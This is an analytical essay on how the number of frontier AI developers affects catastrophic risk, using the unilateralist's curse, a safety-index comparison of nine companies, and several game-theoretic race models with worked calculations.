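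Some people doubt that unilateral action is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who promoted handwashing against his colleagues' opinion. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might have done harm in the past, when pressure to conform was already strong. But this history is a weak guide to actions that could end civilisation, since nobody could look back on one that did.

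Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist can propose a promising malaria drug despite some doubts, because later trials should catch any dangerous side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would involve all three. Governments have since become more active. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, though such an order only works while the developer still controls the model.

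### Releases, open weights and theft

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the company loses this control when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. The unilateralist's curse is therefore most serious for open weights, because no one can undo a company's mistaken release.

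The usual defence of an open release is that it adds little danger if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging releases by this added danger, or marginal risk. That is reasonable for the fifth company to publish a capability, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the first. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge related to biological risks. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding it would have prevented little.

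A developer can give a new model to defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice and finds that the benefit depends on how far the defenders' AI is ahead of the attackers', not on how capable either is. A rival that releases a similar model to everyone would close that gap.

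The risk that someone steals model weights depends on the company with the worst security. Suppose thieves would succeed against three companies 5%, 10% and 40% of the time. If they know this, they will attack the third, and better security at the other two won't help. Nobody has published a good comparison of how well companies protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this because they rarely disclose it.

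### How much safety practices differ

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does compare many other practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table also shows scores from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

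| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The lowest score is 2.01 among the three companies that take turns in the lead, 0.65 among the five with the most computing power (those three plus Meta and xAI), and 0.33 among all nine. Among the eight companies scored in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19, almost entirely because the lowest score fell.

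Of the nine companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks vary in how often companies run tests and in whether a company might delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). xAI's framework contains danger thresholds, but the index found no procedure connecting them to release decisions.

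The scores are a rough guide to caution. They depend heavily on what companies disclose, and answering the institute's questionnaire itself raises a company's score. The four lowest-scoring companies are the four that did not answer it. Companies also score higher for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, though a careful company could reasonably reject that call.

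Even the leaders got no better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so their high scores don't mean they are safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that companies should commit to pausing if they cannot put the necessary safeguards in place. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause, and some now take competitors' actions into account. The least careful company can therefore lower the others' standards as well as cause harm itself.

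### Companies that one person controls

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls xAI and Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. Some people who worry about AI risk argue that companies like these are more likely to behave in extreme ways, because nobody can outvote the person in charge.

In the model of the curse, if five companies each follow one person's estimate, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release is 58%. If each company instead follows the average estimate of five directors whose errors are independent, the chance falls to 6%. But directors tend to choose colleagues who think like them, so their errors are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 40%.

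The index offers a little support. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all score well below the top three. Between the two editions, xAI's and DeepSeek's scores changed the most and Meta's rose by 0.22, while the top three's changed by 0.07 or less. But Z.ai's fell by 0.24, and xAI's may have fallen partly because it didn't answer the questionnaire this time. Eight companies and two editions are too few to settle the matter.

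Control can also be shared more in name than in practice. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives.

Individual control also has advantages. One person who becomes frightened can stop a project quickly, while a committee may argue until it is too late. If the world is heading for disaster anyway, an individual's unusual decisions might avert it. But a single company can release a model and cannot pause the whole industry, so unless that changes, an unusually reckless company will probably do more harm than an unusually careful one does good.

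### Are newcomers more or less careful?

New developers may tend to be optimists, because people who think frontier AI is too dangerous mostly don't start companies to build it. But some founders enter because they are worried and want to influence how the technology develops. The index contains examples of both. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, have the three lowest scores, while Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has the highest. Young companies may also score badly because they have written fewer policies.

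Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk depends on how developers' results combine. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a third joins them. In the table, failures are assumed to be independent, and every developer is assumed to be equally likely to arrive first.

| Newcomer's chance of failure | Risk if the first to arrive decides | Risk if one failure is enough |
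|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 17% | 43% |

If the first developer to build advanced AI determines the long-run outcome, a newcomer lowers the risk whenever it is safer than the average existing developer. If a single developer's failure is enough to cause a bad outcome, even a very careful newcomer adds some risk, unless it replaces a more dangerous developer or shares a safety method with the others.

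Caution may also slow a developer down. If the newcomer with a 2% chance of failure arrives first only one time in ten, it reduces the risk from 10% to 9.2% instead of 7%. A reckless newcomer that skips precautions to get ahead would have more influence than the table shows.

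## How competition changes speed and safety

Rivals can also make a careful developer less careful. If a round of safety tests takes two months and a competitor is one month behind, a developer that runs the tests gives up its lead. Economists and AI researchers study this incentive with game-theoretic models called race models, in which developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. To solve a race model, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

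Three race models deal directly with the number of developers, N, and in all three, more developers usually make the race more dangerous. The exceptions depend on what a newcomer brings and what developers know about one another.

### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models N teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Because the first team to arrive decides the outcome, the losers' precautions make no difference, and N can affect the risk only by changing how teams behave.

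A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

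Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with all values equally likely. This maximum is called the capability weight because it determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

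In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All N teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/N chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These have a probability of 1/N, so the cost is ε/N. In equilibrium, the gain equals the cost, which gives

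s = μ/(eN),

or full safety if μ is at least eN. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(eN).

With an enmity of 1 and a capability weight of 1, the risk is 1 − 1/N, or 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. When there are more teams, each has less to lose by cutting corners, because its own precautions only matter if it wins, and it wins less often. Cutting corners doesn't become any more effective as teams are added.

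The number of teams (N) and the enmity between them (e) appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. For example, ten teams can be as safe as two if the enmity between them is one-fifth as great.

### What teams know about one another

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not anybody else's. A strong team can afford more precautions than a weak one, and in equilibrium a team with capability c chooses

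s = c / (1 + e(N − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins. Each extra rival makes the denominator larger, so a team of any given capability takes fewer precautions.

In the third case, everybody knows everybody's capability. The winner is again the most capable team, but its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second. To overtake a winner with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what its victory would then be worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, and the highest safety level at which the leader is secure is

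s = Δ/e,

again up to 1. With N teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(N + 1). The more teams there are, the closer the runner-up tends to be, and the fewer precautions the leader can afford.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Capability weight | What teams know | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
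| 1 | Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Their own capability | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 14% | 22% | 38% |

In every case, development is safest when teams know neither how capable they are nor how close their rivals are. Without that information, a weak team has no special reason to gamble, and a team with a rival close behind has no special reason to hurry.

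### When more teams lower the risk

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one row of the table. When teams know only their own capability and the capability weight is 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5 on a scale that goes up to 5. A disaster therefore requires both teams to fall below 1.5, which has a probability of 0.3², or 9%. When that happens, the winner's average risk of disaster is one in three, so the overall probability of disaster is 3.0%.

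With five teams, each is under more pressure, and the cutoff for full safety rises to 3. But the winner takes a risk only if all five teams fall below the cutoff, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. When that happens, the best team tends to be only just below the cutoff, so the winner's average risk is one in six instead of one in three. The overall risk is therefore a sixth of 7.8%, or 1.3%.

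Adding a team therefore makes every weak team more reckless but also makes a weak winner less likely. At a capability weight of 1, even the strongest possible team is below the cutoff, so every winner takes risks and the added recklessness matters more. At a weight of 5, the lower chance of a weak winner matters more until there are four teams, when the risk is lowest, at just under 1.3%. The risk reaches 17% with ten teams, because by then the cutoff has risen past the top of the scale and no team is fully safe.

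So the exception holds only when skill matters far more than risk-taking, the number of teams is moderate, and teams don't know how strong their rivals are. The last condition only partly fits the frontier developers of late 2026. Public tests show how their released models compare, and the top three are often within a few months of each other, which resembles the case where everyone's capability is known and the runner-up is close. But developers also have stronger unreleased models, which are harder for rivals to judge.

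### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In the model just described, a new team brings its own talent and money. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms share a fixed pool of resources, so a newcomer adds a rival without adding resources.

The resulting shift from safety to speed tends to make advanced AI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to end in doom when it arrives. A newcomer cannot create an exception like the one above by adding talent, because the industry as a whole gains none.

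In the model, firms can expect to benefit from building advanced AI as long as the market is below the critical size. Above that size, they still race to build it, even though its expected value to them is negative.

A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm if the AI is safe, losing to a safe AI is worth 0, and doom is worth −200 to every firm. If the chance of doom is 20%, a firm that builds the AI can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. If more competition raises the chance of doom to 40%, the expected payoff falls to −20. It turns negative when the chance of doom passes one in three, so the critical market size is the number of firms that pushes the chance past that point.

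At a 40% chance of doom, every firm would prefer that nobody built the AI, but no firm can ensure that alone. Suppose two equal firms are racing. If one drops out and the other carries on with the same chance of doom, the firm that left can expect −80. If it stays, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 60 after allowing for doom, so it can expect 30 − 80, or −50. Both firms therefore stay in, although each would get 0 if neither built the AI. With ten equal firms, staying is worth −74, which is still better than −80.

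Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some heads of AI companies spend billions of dollars building advanced AI while warning about its dangers and asking for regulation.

### Can the fear of catastrophe stop a race?

In the example, the expected loss from doom is 80 whether the firm stays or leaves, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy advanced AI, and concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter anybody. If each firm would lose 2,000 from doom instead of 200, staying would be worth −770 and leaving −800. Both firms would still race, even though the AI would have an expected value of −740 to whichever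 firm built it. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy AI at a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The cancellation depends on what happens after a firm drops out. Suppose the remaining firm, no longer under pressure, slowed down and cut the chance of doom from 40% to 20%. In the original example, the firm that left would then have an expected payoff of −40, better than the −50 it would get by staying. Tan's players have little hope of this, because the race is already under way, second place is worth almost nothing, and waiting doesn't protect anyone from the first mover's mistakes.

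Restraint works better if rivals can see it and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Only further advances create danger, and a firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it has already built. As the technology advances, the danger eventually reaches a level at which a firm with no active rival would prefer to stop. Once both firms reach that level, either one can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. So if the firms observe each other perfectly, the race never goes past that level.

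The argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and this continues until the last firm also prefers to stop. But the number of firms, N, can still affect the level of risk at which they stop. Suppose firms earn shares of a fixed prize, and each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against any rival by e^k (where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity). When N firms are level, progress raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of k(1 − 1/N) a month. The firms stop when the monthly risk of disaster reaches that rate, which is k/2 for two firms and 2k/3 for three. The rate stays below k however many firms join.

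This depends on fast and reliable information. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would continue whatever happened.

A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back in the main kind of equilibrium the paper considers. In between, either can happen, so two industries facing the same danger could behave differently because their firms have different expectations of each other. Delays between building a model and releasing it make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

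Information makes races safer in these two papers and more dangerous in the 2013 model because developers learn different things and can respond in different ways. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose their precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can change course. A public ranking of AI models shows companies who is ahead, while a way to check that a rival has paused would let them see what that rival is doing.

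### The price of a month

Gan's race model quantifies the incentive for AI labs to hurry. It covers an AI takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to research that makes its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

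The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes very powerful, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But it also means living longer with the risk from AI that already exists. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is larger, so delay makes the world safer.

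A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough to make up for what the lab loses. Gan calls the minimum reduction required the lab's hurdle. A lab with a higher hurdle moves faster.

To find the hurdle, suppose that N labs are tied and one considers arriving a month earlier. Doing so would change three things for that lab.

It receives its rewards a month sooner, which raises their present value by the monthly discount rate, r.

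A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as leadership of the market. This part of the model is a contest, in which a lab's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals. As in the example of the fixed prize, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any rival by e^k, so k measures how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates. If a lab's chance of winning is initially 1/N, a one-month head start adds about k(N − 1)/N² to it. If the prize makes up a share q of everything the labs together stand to gain, this raises the lab's expected reward by a proportion of about k(N − 1)q/N.

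Hurrying also makes a catastrophe more likely. In the main version of Gan's model, each lab is responsible for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so hurrying by a month adds V/N to the total hazard and lowers the lab's expected reward by the same proportion.

The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)q/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)q.

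If a common rule set the same speed for every lab, no lab could win the prize by hurrying, and whoever set the rule would have to consider the danger from the whole industry. The hurdle would then be just r.

The difference between the two hurdles has two parts. The first, (N − 1)r, comes from the hazard externality, which is the danger from a lab's speed that the lab ignores because it falls on others. The second, k(N − 1)q, comes from the contest. When one lab improves its chance of winning, it reduces the other labs' chances by the same total amount, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

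### From two labs to four

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and k at about 7.5% a month, and makes the prize worth three times what a lab would keep if it lost. With three labs, q is 50% and the hurdle is about 8.3% a month (0.75% + 7.5%).

| | Prize's share, q | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
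| Common rule | does not matter | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 60% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 43% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The prize's share of what the labs together could lose, q, falls as labs join, because their combined losses other than the prize grow. But the number of rivals each lab faces, N − 1, grows faster than q shrinks, so the hurdle keeps rising. A fifth lab would raise the hurdle to about 12.5%, though four labs already do as much capability research as the model allows.

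Catastrophe is much more likely when labs both compete for a prize and undercount the danger they create than when they do only one of these. With three labs, its probability would be 12% without the contest, and 33% with the contest if each lab took full account of the danger from its own research. Together, the two forces raise it to 75%, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize.

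These inputs are illustrative. Gan set k without measuring it, by assuming that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and working out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether three labs would really race this hard. It is more useful for showing how incentives change when a lab joins or leaves.

The intensity of the contest can matter as much as the number of labs. If k were half as large, three labs would have a 49% probability of catastrophe, slightly less than two labs in the original contest. If k were twice as large, the probability would be 81%, the same as for four labs in the original contest. A merger that left two labs instead of three would therefore do little to reduce the risk if it also made arriving first much more valuable.

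In Gan's alternative version, where each new lab brings its own danger, the hurdle becomes

V = 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)q.

The 3 is there because Gan uses the three-lab case to set the danger per lab. With the same inputs, the hurdle is about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each lab slows down a little, because the share of its own danger that it ignores stops growing while the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. In the cases Gan calculates, the extra labs still add more danger than the others remove by slowing down.

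### What happens to the spread

Gan does not report variances, but they can be calculated with the two-outcome formula, p(1 − p). The table shows variances calculated the same way for the 2013 model, in the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and both enmity and the capability weight are 1.

| | Gan's scenario: probability of catastrophe | Gan's scenario: variance | 2013 model: probability of disaster | 2013 model: variance |
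|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 6% | 0.06 | 0% | 0 |
| Two developers | 53% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Three developers | 75% | 0.19 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Four developers | 81% | 0.15 | 75% | 0.19 |

In both Gan's scenario and the 2013 model, competition first widens the spread of outcomes and then narrows it around catastrophe. Without a race, which means a common rule in Gan's scenario and a lone team in the 2013 model, people can be fairly confident of a good outcome. With two developers racing, the chance of a good outcome is close to even.

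Competition starts to narrow the spread of outcomes only once the chance of catastrophe passes 50%. When Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The variance is 0.04 under the common rule and 0.19 in the race, so competition widens the spread in this case. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate should therefore expect racing to make the future worse on average and less certain.

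In the exceptional case where more teams make the race safer, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% and the variance from 0.029 to 0.013.

### What stays the same when a developer joins

The models change N in different ways, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Model | What a newcomer brings | What developers choose | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
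| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own capability, which may be the highest | How many precautions to take | Usually more dangerous, with one exception |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing, because the others' resources are divided again | How to split resources between speed and safety | Faster and more dangerous |
| Gan, main version | Its own computing power but no extra danger at a given speed | How fast to go, with safety spending fixed | Each lab speeds up until it reaches the limit |
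| Gan, alternative version | Its own computing power and its own danger | How fast to go, with safety spending fixed | Each lab may slow down, but total risk rises in the cases calculated |

The first model is the only one in which a newcomer can be so much better than everyone else that it wins without taking risks. In Gan's model, all labs have the same technology and computing power, so a newcomer can only add to the pressure. None of the three models includes the possibility that a newcomer discovers a safety method and shares it with its rivals, which was the main argument for having several developers when behaviour was fixed. The models may therefore exaggerate the harm newcomers cause.

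Such models may also understate the danger that extra developers add. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careless developer that loses the race does no damage. If developers that finished second or third could also cause a disaster, extra developers would add danger directly as well as by making the winner hurry.

These results also don't cover every kind of race. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) even finds that players beyond the second make a race less reckless.

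Real newcomers fall somewhere between the models. They can buy new chips, but experienced researchers are harder to find, and until more are trained, a company that hires them from its rivals is only dividing the existing supply. The effect of another developer may therefore depend on whether chips or people are scarcer when it arrives.

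## Why the step from one developer to two may matter most

A race starts when a lone developer gains its first rival, and a third or fourth developer only joins it. If rivalry itself is the main danger, most of the harm comes from going from one developer to two, so a government that cannot prevent a second developer may gain little by limiting the number to two.

Polborn goes further, with a model in which two is usually the worst possible number.

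### One threshold for everybody

Polborn treats the danger from AI as a fact that is the same for every developer. During the Second World War, physicists in the United States and Germany worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Whether it would depended on physics, so the answer was the same for both countries.

Each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI, for example by letting it do more without supervision. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the developer that has loosened its restrictions furthest.

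In the urn comparison, each new project drew another ball. Here, all developers face the same threshold, so adding developers adds no draws. If ten developers stop at the same point on the scale, either all are safe or none is, so the risk is no higher than if only one had stopped there.

The shared threshold also pushes developers to the same level of caution. A developer that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. How lax they all become depends on the developer that most wants to win.

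### Why a third developer can make the others more careful

If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. A developer that has loosened its restrictions to a level x wins with probability

x^a / (the sum of x^a over all developers),

where a measures how decisive a better AI is. Losing safely is worth 0 to a developer, a catastrophe is worth −1, and winning is worth v. If v is 0.5, for example, winning is half as good as a catastrophe is bad.

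If one of N evenly matched developers loosens its restrictions by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about a(N − 1)/N² percentage points. When a is 3, the increase is 0.75 points with two developers but only 0.27 with ten, because a slightly better AI is less likely to beat nine rivals than to beat one.

The downside is a higher chance of catastrophe, in which the developer would lose 1 as well as its expected winnings of v/N. The loss of 1 doesn't shrink as more developers join because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead". This is an important difference from the main version of Gan's model, where each lab takes account of a smaller share of the danger when there are more labs.

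Dividing the gain by the size of the loss gives

a × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)).

Developers keep loosening their restrictions until loosening them by another 1% would cut the chance of survival by this percentage. The part after *a* is the pressure that comes from the number of developers. The table shows this pressure for *v* = 0.5 and the resulting risk if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale.

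| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to loosen restrictions | 0 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| Chance of catastrophe if a is 3 | 0% | 23% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| Chance of catastrophe if a is 30 | 0% | 75% | 74% | 72% | 68% |

Extra developers bring little benefit when having a better AI largely determines who wins. With ten developers and a = 30, the formula alone would give a risk of 56%, but it accounts only for small changes in a developer's restrictions. At that risk, one developer could raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 60% by loosening its restrictions 9% further than the rest. Such jumps stop being worthwhile only when the risk reaches 68%.

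In this example, the first rival always makes outcomes worse and less certain. Later rivals improve the average but can widen or narrow the spread. Going from two developers to ten lowers the variance from 0.18 to 0.12 if a is 3. If a is 30, the same change raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.22, because the risk falls towards 50%.

These results also assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium. They could always end up in another, where they all drop their restrictions completely, because no developer can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in thinking that people would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, but doing so seems harder for ten developers than for two.

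### When two is not the worst number

Polborn proved that the pressure falls with every developer after the second if v is below 1. More generally, under the formula, adding a developer to a group of N reduces the pressure only if v is less than N² − N − 1, which is 1 for two developers, 5 for three and 11 for four. The pressure is therefore highest with three developers if v is between 1 and 5, and with four if v is between 5 and 11. If v is 10, for example, the pressure is 0.417 for two developers, 0.513 for three, 0.536 for four and 0.533 for five.

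A v of 1 means a developer is indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet. A developer with a v of 10 would accept a 91% chance of catastrophe for a 9% chance of winning. That sounds absurd for a company, but less so for a government that expects defeat to mean conquest, because losing is then nearly as bad as the catastrophe. In the 2013 race model, an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a v of 1, and an enmity of 0.9 to a v of 9.

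Even with a v of 10, the first rival adds far more pressure than the next two together. As v grows without limit, the pressure approaches 1 − 1/N, so each new developer adds pressure, but less than the one before.

The benefit of a third developer is also easy to lose if some developers want to win more than others. Suppose a third developer joins two that each have a v of 0.5. The keenest developer determines how far they all go, so the newcomer raises the risk if its v is above about 0.53. A larger group is more likely to include an unusually keen developer.

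The shared threshold is probably the most important assumption. If developers behaved as in the table's row where a is 3, but each had its own independent threshold, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41% with two developers, 63% with five and 76% with ten. A shared threshold makes sense if the danger is that nobody's methods can control AI above a certain level of ability, but less sense if the danger is a theft or a mistake inside one company.

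### A lone developer takes risks too

In Polborn's model, a lone developer takes no risk because it is certain to win the prize no matter how weak its AI is. But a real company without rivals could still earn more by building a more powerful AI.

Fudenberg and Koh include this motive in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms that can see one another stop will all stop once the danger is high enough. In one of their examples, a firm's profits depend on the size of the prize, which grows as the firm's technology improves, and on its share of the prize. If the prize grows at a rate b and k measures how strongly a lead affects shares, N level firms will stop no later than when the hazard reaches

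b + k(1 − 1/N).

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the two-firm case with b at 0.3, k at 1, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Using the same numbers for other values of N gives these results:

| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hazard that firms accept | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Chance of disaster before they stop | 22% | 78% | 85% | 89% | 92% |

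For two or more firms, these figures are upper limits. The first rival adds at most 56 percentage points to the risk, and the next eight together add at most 14. Extra rivals never lower the risk here, but the step from one firm to two still matters most.

How much the step from one developer to two matters depends on how far the prize grows without competition. If b were 1 instead of 0.3, a lone firm would face an 86% chance of disaster before it stopped, and adding a rival would raise this to at most 96%. Keeping a single developer therefore helps little if that developer would take enormous risks anyway.

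### The first rival and the option to wait

A rival can also make waiting less useful. Tan studies the decision to deploy a finished AI that is safe with probability s. Deployment costs I. If the AI is safe, the first developer to deploy it gets its whole value, V. If it isn't, everyone suffers a loss, D.

A developer with no rivals can avoid the danger by doing nothing, so it deploys only if its expected profit is positive:

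V > (I + (1 − s)D) / s.

If a rival is ready to deploy, the expected loss of (1 − s)D is the same whoever goes first and cancels out, so the developer deploys if

V > I / s.

For example, suppose the cost is 10, the loss from catastrophe is 100 and the AI is 80% likely to be safe. A lone developer waits until the AI is worth at least 37.5, while a developer with a rival deploys as soon as it is worth 12.5. If the loss were 1,000, the lone developer would wait until the AI was worth at least 262.5, but the developer with a rival would still deploy at 12.5.

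The problem is even worse if developers distrust each other's safety work. If each thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, each sees going first as a way to protect the world. In the example with a loss of 100, a developer with this belief would deploy even an AI of no value. With this distrust, a larger possible catastrophe makes developers hurry more.

Tan's formal model has only two players. Tan argues that the loss would also cancel with more players, because it would appear in every player's payoff, but leaves the full analysis to later work. If this is right, adding a second developer lowers the threshold for deployment from 37.5 to 12.5, and adding a third doesn't change it. But a third developer might still lead to earlier deployment by reaching that threshold sooner than the others.

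Sharing the AI's value weakens the incentive to go first. In the example, guaranteeing the second developer 40% of that value would make both developers wait as long as a planner who counted both their losses would.

### Can two rivals hold back?

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies expressed support.

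In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would do this without being forced. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Each firm can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

In one illustration, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match safety research, each makes an extra 0.5 units of progress per unit of time, so its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard from getting ahead of safety research is a constant below 0.5, then for the firms the extra growth is worth the danger, and they cannot sustain pacing.

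If the hazard is above 1, the leading firm would rather slow down even if its rival always raced, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

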